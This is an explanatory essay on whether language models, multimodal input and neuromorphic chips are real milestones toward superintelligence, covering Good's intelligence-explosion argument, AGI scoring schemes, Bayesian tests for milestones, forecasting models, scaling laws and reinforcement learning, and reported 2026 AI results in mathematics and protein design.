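# Language models, multisensory input and neuromorphic chips as milestones on the path to superintelligence

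## The technologies said to lead to superintelligence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Popular explanations of how someone might build one tend to include the same technologies, such as large language models like those behind ChatGPT, "multisensory" AI that handles pictures and sound as well as text, and neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve tissue.

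In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it excels in only one field. A large company can do things no single person can, but in Bostrom's view it doesn't qualify either, because it is not an intellect and does many things worse than a person does. He points out, for example, that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His definition allows a superintelligence to be a digital computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory, whether or not it is conscious. It therefore doesn't require any particular technology, and a claim that one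 leads to superintelligence needs its own argument.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. Tim Mucci and Cole Stryker (2023), in IBM's explainer on superintelligence, define AGI as the ability to learn and solve problems as broadly and flexibly as a person can. *What is artificial superintelligence (ASI)?*, an explainer from the technology publisher TechTarget, adds self-awareness, consciousness and fine motor skills, a much more demanding standard. Writers disagree almost as much about superintelligence. Brent Smolinski, an IBM vice president, remarks in IBM's *AI superintelligence* that six computer scientists would give twelve different definitions of it. His own definition includes consciousness, which Bostrom's does not require.

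### Good's argument

The best-known argument for expecting superintelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

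B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that a machine only as clever as a person would not be worth building, because people can produce human brains far more easily by having children. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one, but he offered no calculation to support this. He also thought, wrongly, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. The missed date does not refute his argument, which is about what would follow if a machine became better than people at designing machines. But the argument leaves open how hard each further improvement would be, and a series of ever smaller improvements would not make an intelligence explosion.

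All three technologies in today's explainers have a forerunner in Good's paper. He wanted the machine to handle ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He also suspected that natural language might be essential to scientific imagination. He wanted the machine's artificial neural network to be well connected to a "sensorium and motorium", meaning senses and limbs, so that it could learn from experience through reward and punishment, much as a child does. He thought a robot body would make the teaching easier.

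Good also expected "ultraparallel" hardware. He reasoned that computers might send pulses a million times faster than neurons, but that the cortex has some five billion neurons (his figure) working at once. He imagined matching that with artificial neurons linked by tiny radio transmitters. He was less sure of this ingredient than of the others, because neurons are unreliable and part of the brain's huge capacity must therefore go to redundancy, which a machine made of reliable parts might not need.

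In Good's paper, these ingredients make the machine capable and easy to teach. The intelligence explosion depends on a different ability, designing better machines, and Good's successors have often confused the two.

### The three technologies

A large language model is a neural network, a program of many simple connected units, that learns to predict text. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, so that one model can hold a conversation, write software and work through mathematics.

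A multisensory model, which researchers more often call multimodal, takes in more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. A person can show it a photograph and ask about the picture aloud. Older systems mostly handled a single kind of data, with one program recognising speech and another labelling pictures.

A neuromorphic chip, such as IBM's TrueNorth, copies features of nerve tissue in its layout or operation. Neuromorphic designs put memory beside the processor, whereas an ordinary computer moves data back and forth between a processor and a separate memory. Many neuromorphic chips also compute only when a signal arrives.

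### The lists of "building blocks"

In IBM's December 2023 explainer, Mucci and Stryker name six "building blocks" of superintelligence: language models with massive datasets, multisensory AI, neural networks, neuromorphic computing, evolutionary computation (which develops solutions through repeated variation and selection) and AI-generated programming. They call these "key technologies that must develop further before ASI [artificial superintelligence] becomes a reality".

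TechTarget lists the same six technologies in the same order and adds four: inventions made by AI, the integration of separate AI systems, whole brain emulation (a digital copy of a scanned brain) and brain implants. It says that creating superintelligence "depends on" continuing innovation in all of them. That cannot be literally true, because brain emulation and brain implants are alternative routes, and a project that succeeded by one would hardly need the other. The six shared items also overlap. Language models are neural networks, and so are nearly all current multimodal models, which means that half of IBM's list describes aspects of one technology.

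Other publications repeat IBM's list. *Superintelligence* (Vallotton, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence department's Cyber-Defence Campus, presents the same six items as technologies that "must be developed" and cites two IBM web pages for them. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025) illustrates the phrase "artificial superintelligence" with a quotation from TechTarget that lists the same technologies. Vallotton's version comes from IBM, and the matching order suggests that TechTarget's shares an origin with it. Readers who see the list in a company's explainer, a trade publication and a government report may therefore mistake repetition for a consensus of independent experts. None of the three supports the list with an experiment, so they are good evidence of what people claim about these technologies but almost no evidence that the claim is true.

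The sources give only brief reasons for their choices. Mucci and Stryker include language models because a superintelligence would need massive datasets to learn about the world, and because language processing would let it understand people and converse with them. TechTarget mentions only conversing and generating content. It is plausible that a superintelligence would need language, and this is hard to avoid under Bostrom's definition, since a system without language could hardly outdo people in social skills. But a technology can be necessary, as electricity is, without being a sign that superintelligence is near.

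Multisensory AI is also described as something superintelligence would need. Mucci and Stryker say that it would let a superintelligence process and interpret many types of data to perform tasks or make decisions, and TechTarget says that a superintelligence "would need to be able to combine all modalities". In 1998, Bostrom argued that reaching superintelligence by imitating the brain would require powerful hardware, suitable learning rules, an adequate initial structure for the network, and a rich flow of sensory input. He thought the video cameras, microphones and touch sensors of the day could easily supply the sensory input, and worried more about the initial structure. The newer explainers have in mind interpreting sights and sounds, which takes more than collecting them. Still, by Bostrom's account the sensory input was available in 1998, when superintelligence was not close, so meeting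 one requirement for superintelligence does not show that it is near.

Mucci and Stryker describe neuromorphic computing as hardware "inspired by the neural and synaptic structures of the human brain". They give no separate reason why it would lead to superintelligence, so their case rests on its likeness to the brain. TechTarget argues that such machines can process and store data in the same place, and that many researchers value their computing power, their plasticity (the capacity to change their connections and adapt) and their tolerance of faults. It also says that neuromorphic computers generate more computing power than "traditional computers and neural networks". But neural networks are software, with no computing power apart from that of the chips they run on.

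### The missing step

Good's argument depends on a machine that improves machines. IBM's explainer treats self-improvement as a property of a finished superintelligence, which "would self-improve as it develops and learns". Mucci and Stryker also say that learning algorithms let AI improve over time and acquire knowledge without explicit programming. They do not explain how better language processing, more senses or brain-like chips would turn this ordinary learning, which people set up and supervise, into self-teaching, where a system sets its own tasks, judges its own success and keeps what it learns. Self-teaching would have to happen across many fields for the intelligence explosion to start without people.

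TechTarget comes closer to describing a mechanism, though for other items on its list. With evolutionary algorithms, developers would generate many AI systems, keep the best performers, and let these improve before the next round of selection. This method has definite steps, but somebody must decide what counts as best, and there is no agreed measure of general intelligence. Programs written by AI and inventions proposed by AI might also extend what AI can do, but these are hoped-for results rather than methods. They still matter for language models, which now write programs. A language model that could improve its own successor would fit Good's argument far better than one that only converses well, but neither explainer includes this point.

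Vallotton's report has a similar gap. It takes over IBM's list, which leaves out self-improvement, so Vallotton had to add that from elsewhere. The report's summary names "methods of self-improvement" as a separate advance, alongside multimodal systems and the transformer, the network design behind most language models.

Forecasters set a stricter standard for a milestone than these pages set for a building block, because a milestone's arrival should change one's estimate of how near superintelligence is. Listing technologies that a superintelligence would use is not enough to show that they are milestones. One would also have to know whether each technology is still missing and whether progress stalls without it.

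### Why IBM would favour this list

IBM sells AI to businesses, and its explainer ends with invitations to deploy AI on the company's platform. It has also invested in brain-inspired hardware for years. AIwire (2019) described "big bets" by IBM Research on TrueNorth and on analogue circuits that use phase-change memory, which stores data in the physical state of a material. IBM's Dario Gil then predicted a new foundation for computing made of "bits plus neurons plus qubits".

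The company's plans reflect the same interests. For 2030 and beyond, IBM's *AI Roadmap* describes memory encodings of different senses, including sight and smell, and hardware with varied artificial neurons and connections that would approach the energy efficiency of biological intelligence. An earlier stage in the April 2025 edition includes agents that learn autonomously, "continually and efficiently", from multimodal input. IBM labels these as goals that it may change or withdraw, and their stated purpose is collaboration between people and machines, not superintelligence. Having a stake in these technologies does not make IBM wrong about them, but the roadmap helps explain why IBM lists neuromorphic computing beside language models when the two are at such different stages of use.

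Not everyone at IBM shares the explainer's optimism. Smolinski called talk of imminent superintelligence "totally exaggerated" and said that something fundamental was missing, partly because a language model needs the whole internet to learn to hold a conversation, while a human being needs "a tiny sliver" of that. *IBM CEO warns there's 'no way' hyperscalers like Google and Amazon will* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported in December 2025 that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, put the chance of reaching AGI with current technology at 1% at most and thought that AGI would need more technologies than language models alone. He was arguing at the time that the largest technology companies could not earn back what they were spending on data centres. The article gives no calculation behind the 1%, so the figure is best read as an informed opinion. Krishna agrees with the explainer that language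 models are not enough on their own, but his view, as reported, does not specify multisensory input, neuromorphic chips or any other addition.

### Statements that have dated

Some of these pages' claims about existing AI are out of date, and some were doubtful when published. Mucci and Stryker wrote that current AI "cannot learn new skills" and relies on "pre-programmed algorithms and data". This conflicts with their own example of ChatGPT, a single model that learned from a huge body of text and code and could then produce poems, scripts and music. They also placed Alexa, Cortana and Siri at "the forefront of conversational AI", a year after ChatGPT's release. TechTarget illustrates language models with GPT-4 and BERT, both long since surpassed, and superhuman programs with the chess engine Fritz.

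AI is no longer limited to what someone programmed. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward instead of by copying examples, to give general-purpose models new skills that nobody wrote into the program. Yet as late as September 2025, Lyons-Cunha, in *What Is Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)?*, described all existing AI as unable to "generalize or learn beyond its programmed functions", and on the same page called chatbots and AI agents "vital precursors" of superintelligence.

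Smolinski's narrower criticism that AI could not learn and adapt in real time has held up better. A language model in everyday use generally does not change its connection strengths in response to what a user teaches it. IBM's *Meta's superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering* mentions researchers working on memory modules and on continual learning, which would let a system keep learning after its training has ended.

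## How to test whether a technology is a milestone

To find out whether language models, multisensory input or neuromorphic chips are milestones, a reader can ask four questions about each:

1. Could people build a superintelligence without it?
2. With everything else fixed, does adding it improve learning across many fields?
3. Does it supply any part of self-teaching: the tasks, the judgement of success, or lasting updates?
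4. Would we see the same progress if superintelligence were far off?

The fourth question restates the definition of a milestone as a test. The other three help answer it because they cover reasons why a technology might matter more on a short path than on a long one.

### Could people build a superintelligence without it?

A single counterexample, which researchers call an existence proof, can show that a technology is unnecessary. For example, people born blind can become excellent mathematicians, so human-level mathematics doesn't require sight. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so existence proofs can only cover particular abilities that a superintelligence would need. Showing that a technology is necessary is even harder, because repeated failures without it may only mean that people haven't tried the right approach.

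A definition of AGI can't replace evidence about whether a technology is a milestone. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses a score based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts the abilities measured by human intelligence tests into broad and narrow ones. The score has ten parts, each worth 10%.

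| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
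| Total | 27% | 57% |

Under this definition of AGI, a system that handles only text scores nothing for sight or hearing. It also loses eight of the ten working-memory points, the ones for remembering sounds, images and combinations of the two, so it can score at most 72%, however well it reasons. AGI therefore requires multisensory input by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Neuromorphic hardware earns no points, because the tests measure only what a system can do.

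Other definitions give different answers. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their list with the sixteen broad abilities in one version of the theory of human intelligence and finds that they dropped six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its measure of generality, so a system with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability would get 0.5 out of 1. A robot body therefore matters for this score but not for Hendrycks and colleagues' score, and neither choice is based on a discovery about what intelligence requires.

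How the scores are combined also matters. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions counts as generally intelligent, however high its score for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an arithmetic mean, so high scores make up for low ones. With a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, GPT-5's total would be zero because it scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

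Their definition has the advantage, noted in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), of fixing the ten abilities in advance, so nobody can quietly shrink the test to the subjects a system is good at. But it leaves out autonomous agency, so a system could in principle score 100% without ever setting itself a task. Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that carries out all of AI research and development without human input. They say it could come before or after AGI and could lead to superintelligence. On their account, then, a system that falls short of AGI, perhaps because it sees badly, might still start the process that Good described.

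### Does adding it improve learning across fields?

The best evidence of whether a technology is a milestone comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. To test multisensory input, developers would train two models of the same design with the same amount of computation, one on text and images and the other on text alone. The amount must be equal because images use computation that could have gone into more text. Developers would then compare the models on subjects that involve no pictures, such as contract law or algebra, since the text-only model would fail to describe photographs simply because it can't see them. For a neuromorphic chip, the fair comparison is with an ordinary chip that does the same learning at the same cost or with the same energy.

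Without an ablation, people easily mistake a component for a cause. GPT-5 scored points on the visual and auditory tests, where GPT-4 scored zero, and it also did far better at mathematics. Much else changed between the two models, so this comparison can't show whether the new senses helped with the mathematics. Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came directly from the visual and auditory tests, and it would have gained those even if seeing and hearing had not improved its performance in any other subject.

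Ablations can mislead as well. A component that helps a small model may add nothing to a large one, or the reverse. Another component may also compensate for the one removed, which makes a useful component look useless.

When researchers can't run an experiment, they sometimes imagine its result instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. It asked how AI progress over the previous decade would have changed with half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, and better algorithms. Respondents thought that all five mattered, and that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most. So many answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question. The five inputs don't include any particular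 kind of sensory data or chip, but a neuromorphic chip could still matter if it made computing cheaper.

### Does it supply any part of self-teaching?

A program that learns chess by playing against itself has all three parts. Playing a copy of itself continually gives it new problems, and the rules of chess determine who has won. After the games, training changes the strengths of the network's connections, so the program keeps what it has learned. It needs no human teacher, but it learns only chess.

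Researchers can test whether a system teaches itself by running a closed-loop experiment, in which it continues without human help. They measure whether it keeps improving, for how long and in how many fields. A demonstration can look closed even though people, for example, chose the problems or wrote the answer key. In that case the technology supplied only part of the loop.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that proposed "canaries", or early warning signs, for AGI. The first on its list was an AI that formulates its own learning problems, which narrowly trained systems could not yet do.

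Several researchers think that judging success is the harder part. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One, from a leading AI company, described a threshold for self-improvement: "Can the model evaluate its own answers?" This person thought that human time would stop limiting progress once a model could do this. Two others said that producing ideas is fairly easy for AI and that the hard part is telling good ideas from bad. Another wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas in areas they had not trained on, which would be evidence of judgement across fields. A PhD student pointed out that checking can also be slow, since confirming that a new drug works may take months or years of laboratory work.

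The third part, lasting updates, corresponds roughly to memory storage, on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers work around this gap by giving the model huge amounts of text each time, which is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, is less sure that the gap has to close first. In the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he suggests that large stores of files and regular retraining might make up for a model's inability to learn continuously. The disagreement is partly about whether the system in question is a single model or all of a company's models taken together, which could learn as a group even if an individual model retains nothing new.

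### Would we see the same progress if superintelligence were far off?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the path to superintelligence is short, say under ten years. Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 have a short path and 80 have a long one. Then something happens that is three times as likely if the path is short. It occurs in 60% of the short-path worlds (12 of 20) and 20% of the long-path ones (16 of 80). The reader must be in one of those 28 worlds, and 12 of them have a short path, so the chance of a short path is now about 43%.

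A different development might occur in 99% of short-path worlds and 90% of long-path ones, which makes it only 1.1 times likelier if the path is short. Seeing it raises the estimate from 20% to about 22%. The figures are invented, but the rule behind them is general. It is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if the path is short ÷ chance of it if the path is long)

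A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 4, or about 43%.

This is why a technology can be necessary for superintelligence and still be a poor milestone. Companies will build cameras that recognise faces and phones that understand speech whether or not superintelligence is close, because people want them. The absence of such a technology can be much more informative than its arrival. In the second example, the development fails to occur in 1% of short-path worlds and 10% of long-path ones, so its failure would cut the estimate from 20% to about 2%.

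Small pieces of evidence add up only if they are independent. Six independent developments with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would raise a 20% probability to about 31%. Counting the overlapping items on IBM's list separately would exaggerate the evidence.

Realistic ratios are hard to find, but forecasters' track records help. If people who expect a short path had predicted recent events much better than people who expect a long one, those events would favour the short path. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* made roughly this comparison. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. On this evidence, the progress of 2025, though impressive, gave little reason to favour one view over the other.

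A technology can also surprise experts without being a milestone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed, so the experts had underestimated progress in programming. How much this should change anyone's estimate for superintelligence depends on whether people who expect a long path to it would have ruled out such fast progress, and many of them would not have.

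One of the early warning signs proposed in 2020 has since appeared: conversation systems that can answer complex questions. This may be evidence that superintelligence is near, but that depends on how likely good chatbots would be even if superintelligence were still 50 years away.

### The milestones forecasters use

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its main milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that gives a company the equivalent of 30 programmers for each one it employs, all as good as its best programmer and working 30 times as fast. The project's December 2025 model has a longer series of milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, which could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. Next comes an AI good enough at AI research to make human researchers in the field obsolete, then one far better at it, and then an AI at least as good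 as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, defined as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

The forecasters at first predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive mainly from the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures it mostly on software tasks. People usually quote it for a 50% success rate, but the forecasters based their threshold for the Automated Coder on an 80% rate. The time horizon worked as a milestone for Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, because they changed their forecasts when it grew faster than they had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated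 Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid 2030.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. For the uplift to reach 20, the level he associates with an Automated Coder, the excess must grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

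Such dates are sensitive to the model's assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the December model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them could move the predicted date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

None of the project's milestones is a new sense or a neuromorphic chip. Its review of older forecasts uses the brain only as a measure of computing power. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations a brain performs per second and asked when computers would match that number, which they could do without being built like a brain. The model also leaves out the automation of hardware research, although Lifland shortens his own forecast of the later stages to allow for it.

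Surveys cover perception and movement more. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked researchers about 32 milestones. A later survey by Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, including folding laundry, wiring a new house and writing a song that could pass for a hit artist's. These are things an AI might achieve, and nobody offered them as causes of later progress. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents to the later survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap, but suggested that some people may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations.

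The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a definition of AGI that covers only non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement by 2050 if it happens. To predict nearer-term progress, the panel forecast time horizons, as the AI Futures Project does.

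*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* sets out the criteria for two questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, both of which include tasks that require sensory input. One requires an AI to do well on a school mathematics exam from images of the pages and to explore a video game from what appears on the screen. The other requires it to pass a two-hour conversation test with images and audio, and to have the robotic skill to assemble a model car. A better camera system would bring an AI closer to meeting these criteria even if it made no difference to the AI's ability to teach itself.

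The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed most often named coding ability as a milestone (eight times), followed by demonstrations of autonomous research (five times). None of them suggested new senses or neuromorphic hardware. The emphasis on coding is unsurprising, because the interviews were about AI that automates AI research, and the team found some participants by searching for papers on that subject. Programming is also unusually easy to measure, since a computer can run the code and check the result. Forecasters may be neglecting other routes partly because nobody has an equally easy test for them.

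## How language models learn, and in how many fields

A language model starts with random connection strengths and learns by predicting what comes next in a text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the next one. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows.

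Suppose the model has read "Water boils at" and the text continues "100 degrees Celsius". It gives "100" a probability of 0.5. Once it has seen "100", it gives "degrees" 0.9, and after that it gives "Celsius" 0.2. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. With natural logarithms, the penalties are 0.69, 0.11 and 1.61. The loss is their average:

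loss = −(log 0.5 + log 0.9 + log 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.80

The training program calculates how a tiny change in each connection strength would affect the loss, then adjusts every strength slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the text contains the right answers.

Most of the loss in this example comes from "Celsius", because the model split its probability between two temperature scales. If it learns the physical fact that water boils at 100 degrees on one scale and 212 on the other, it can give "Celsius" a probability of 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.34. The same connections must also predict the next passage, which might be a French contract or a computer program. There are far too few connections to store every passage word for word, so a rule that helps with thousands of passages reduces the loss more than a memorised sentence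 does. This is why varied text pushes a model to learn many fields at once. But a fact that hardly ever appears in writing barely affects the average loss, and a model lowers its loss by predicting a common mistake just as it does by predicting a truth.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020) showed that GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, could add numbers though nobody had trained it specifically to do so. Given a few examples in its input, it got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. The team searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memorization explains little of the result.

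### Scaling laws and the supply of text

For several years, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and giving them more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of connection strengths, or parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms measure the loss added by the model's limited size and by its limited training data. The team's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

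DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. DeepMind later built Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, and it beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on an exam covering 57 subjects. So developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used. A small difference in loss can also go with a large difference in ability, and the formula does not predict which abilities will improve.

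The scaling law predicts diminishing returns. With β = 0.28, halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed the data from the original paper's graphs and found that the published numbers fitted it badly. Their estimate of β, 0.37, lowers the factor to about seven. The exponents describe one kind of model trained on one kind of text and shouldn't be assumed to apply to others.

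Text is also finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho, Sevilla and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, already trained on some 36 trillion tokens, including text generated by other models. Developers can also reuse text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush, Barak and colleagues, 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but that further repeats added less and less.

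As text ran short, developers found another way to train models, which prevented the sharp slowdown in progress that the formula alone might have led one to expect.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

A model trained only to predict text learns to continue a solution as people would write it, whether or not it is correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correct solutions. OpenAI released the first well-known model trained this way, o1, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then published a detailed description of its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

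The model writes, say, 16 attempts at a problem. A verifier, which reliably checks whether an answer is right, gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. In mathematics, the verifier can be a short program that compares the final answer with an answer key. In software, it can be a set of tests that the code must pass. If four attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes the tokens in those four attempts more likely and the tokens in the other 12 less likely.

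If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works best on problems that a model can solve some of the time.

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a model that had learned mainly by predicting text, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model began to write longer reasoning and recheck its steps, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 build on this kind of training.

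Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025), a study that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, found that performance follows an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling, which some changes to the method can raise. Checkable answers are also much scarcer in some fields than in others. A program can check the solution to an equation in a fraction of a second, but no program can reliably grade a legal strategy or a history of the Ottoman Empire.

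### Mathematics and proteins in late 2026

This training has gone furthest in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a known estimate. His hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Earlier in 2026, an employee of the AI company Anthropic asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but it drew on decades of work by mathematicians to raise the known minimum share of these zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

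On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where he thought he could combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a key suggestion near the end of the proof. Harrison Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) that the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge instead released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

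The check also relied heavily on people. Volunteers maintain Mathlib, the Lean library that contains the agreed statement of the hypothesis, and independent mathematicians confirmed within a day that the proof establishes that statement. The proof settles the hypothesis, but because Alpöge and Claude worked together, it is weaker evidence of how far Claude would have got alone.

Two weeks later, an unnamed internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the claim that any space matching the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and the four-dimensional sphere is its counterpart in five-dimensional space. Two spaces match continuously, and topologists treat them as the same, if a continuous map pairs their points one to one and its inverse is also continuous. They match smoothly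 if there is such a map with no kinks or infinite slopes in either the map or its inverse. The function y = x³ is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, is not, because it has an infinite slope at zero.

To disprove the conjecture, the model needed a space that matches the sphere continuously but not smoothly. It used invariants, quantities that must agree whenever two spaces are smoothly equivalent. A single disagreement rules out every map at once, whereas checking maps one at a time would never finish. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes two proofs. The one that Lean has checked counts "monopoles", solutions to certain equations. The other uses a theory that people had built for such problems. Kim Morrison, who defined the theory's "lasagna modules" with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture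 is apparently false!* (2026) that this proof follows a programme the three had helped to develop. People therefore supplied the question and some of the best tools. GeekRadar mentions no human guide comparable to Alpöge, which makes this result stronger evidence than the Riemann proof of what a model can do by itself.

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes a general-purpose model designing proteins with reasoning and ordinary code. GPT-6.2 proposed three-dimensional shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five human target proteins. OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. Each target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for IL-17A.

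Specialised software did important parts of this work. As Faisal explains in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026), SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, the units that make up a protein, to fit the proposed shapes. Two other programs, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, then selected the most promising candidates for the laboratory. The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of several programs used together. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's model wrote new amino-acid sequences for known structures, and 85% of its designs for one target attached to it, as did 62% of its designs for another.

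Comparisons with specialised systems give mixed results. The table combines figures from Faisal with those in 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Designing a protein around a required feature, in simulation | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
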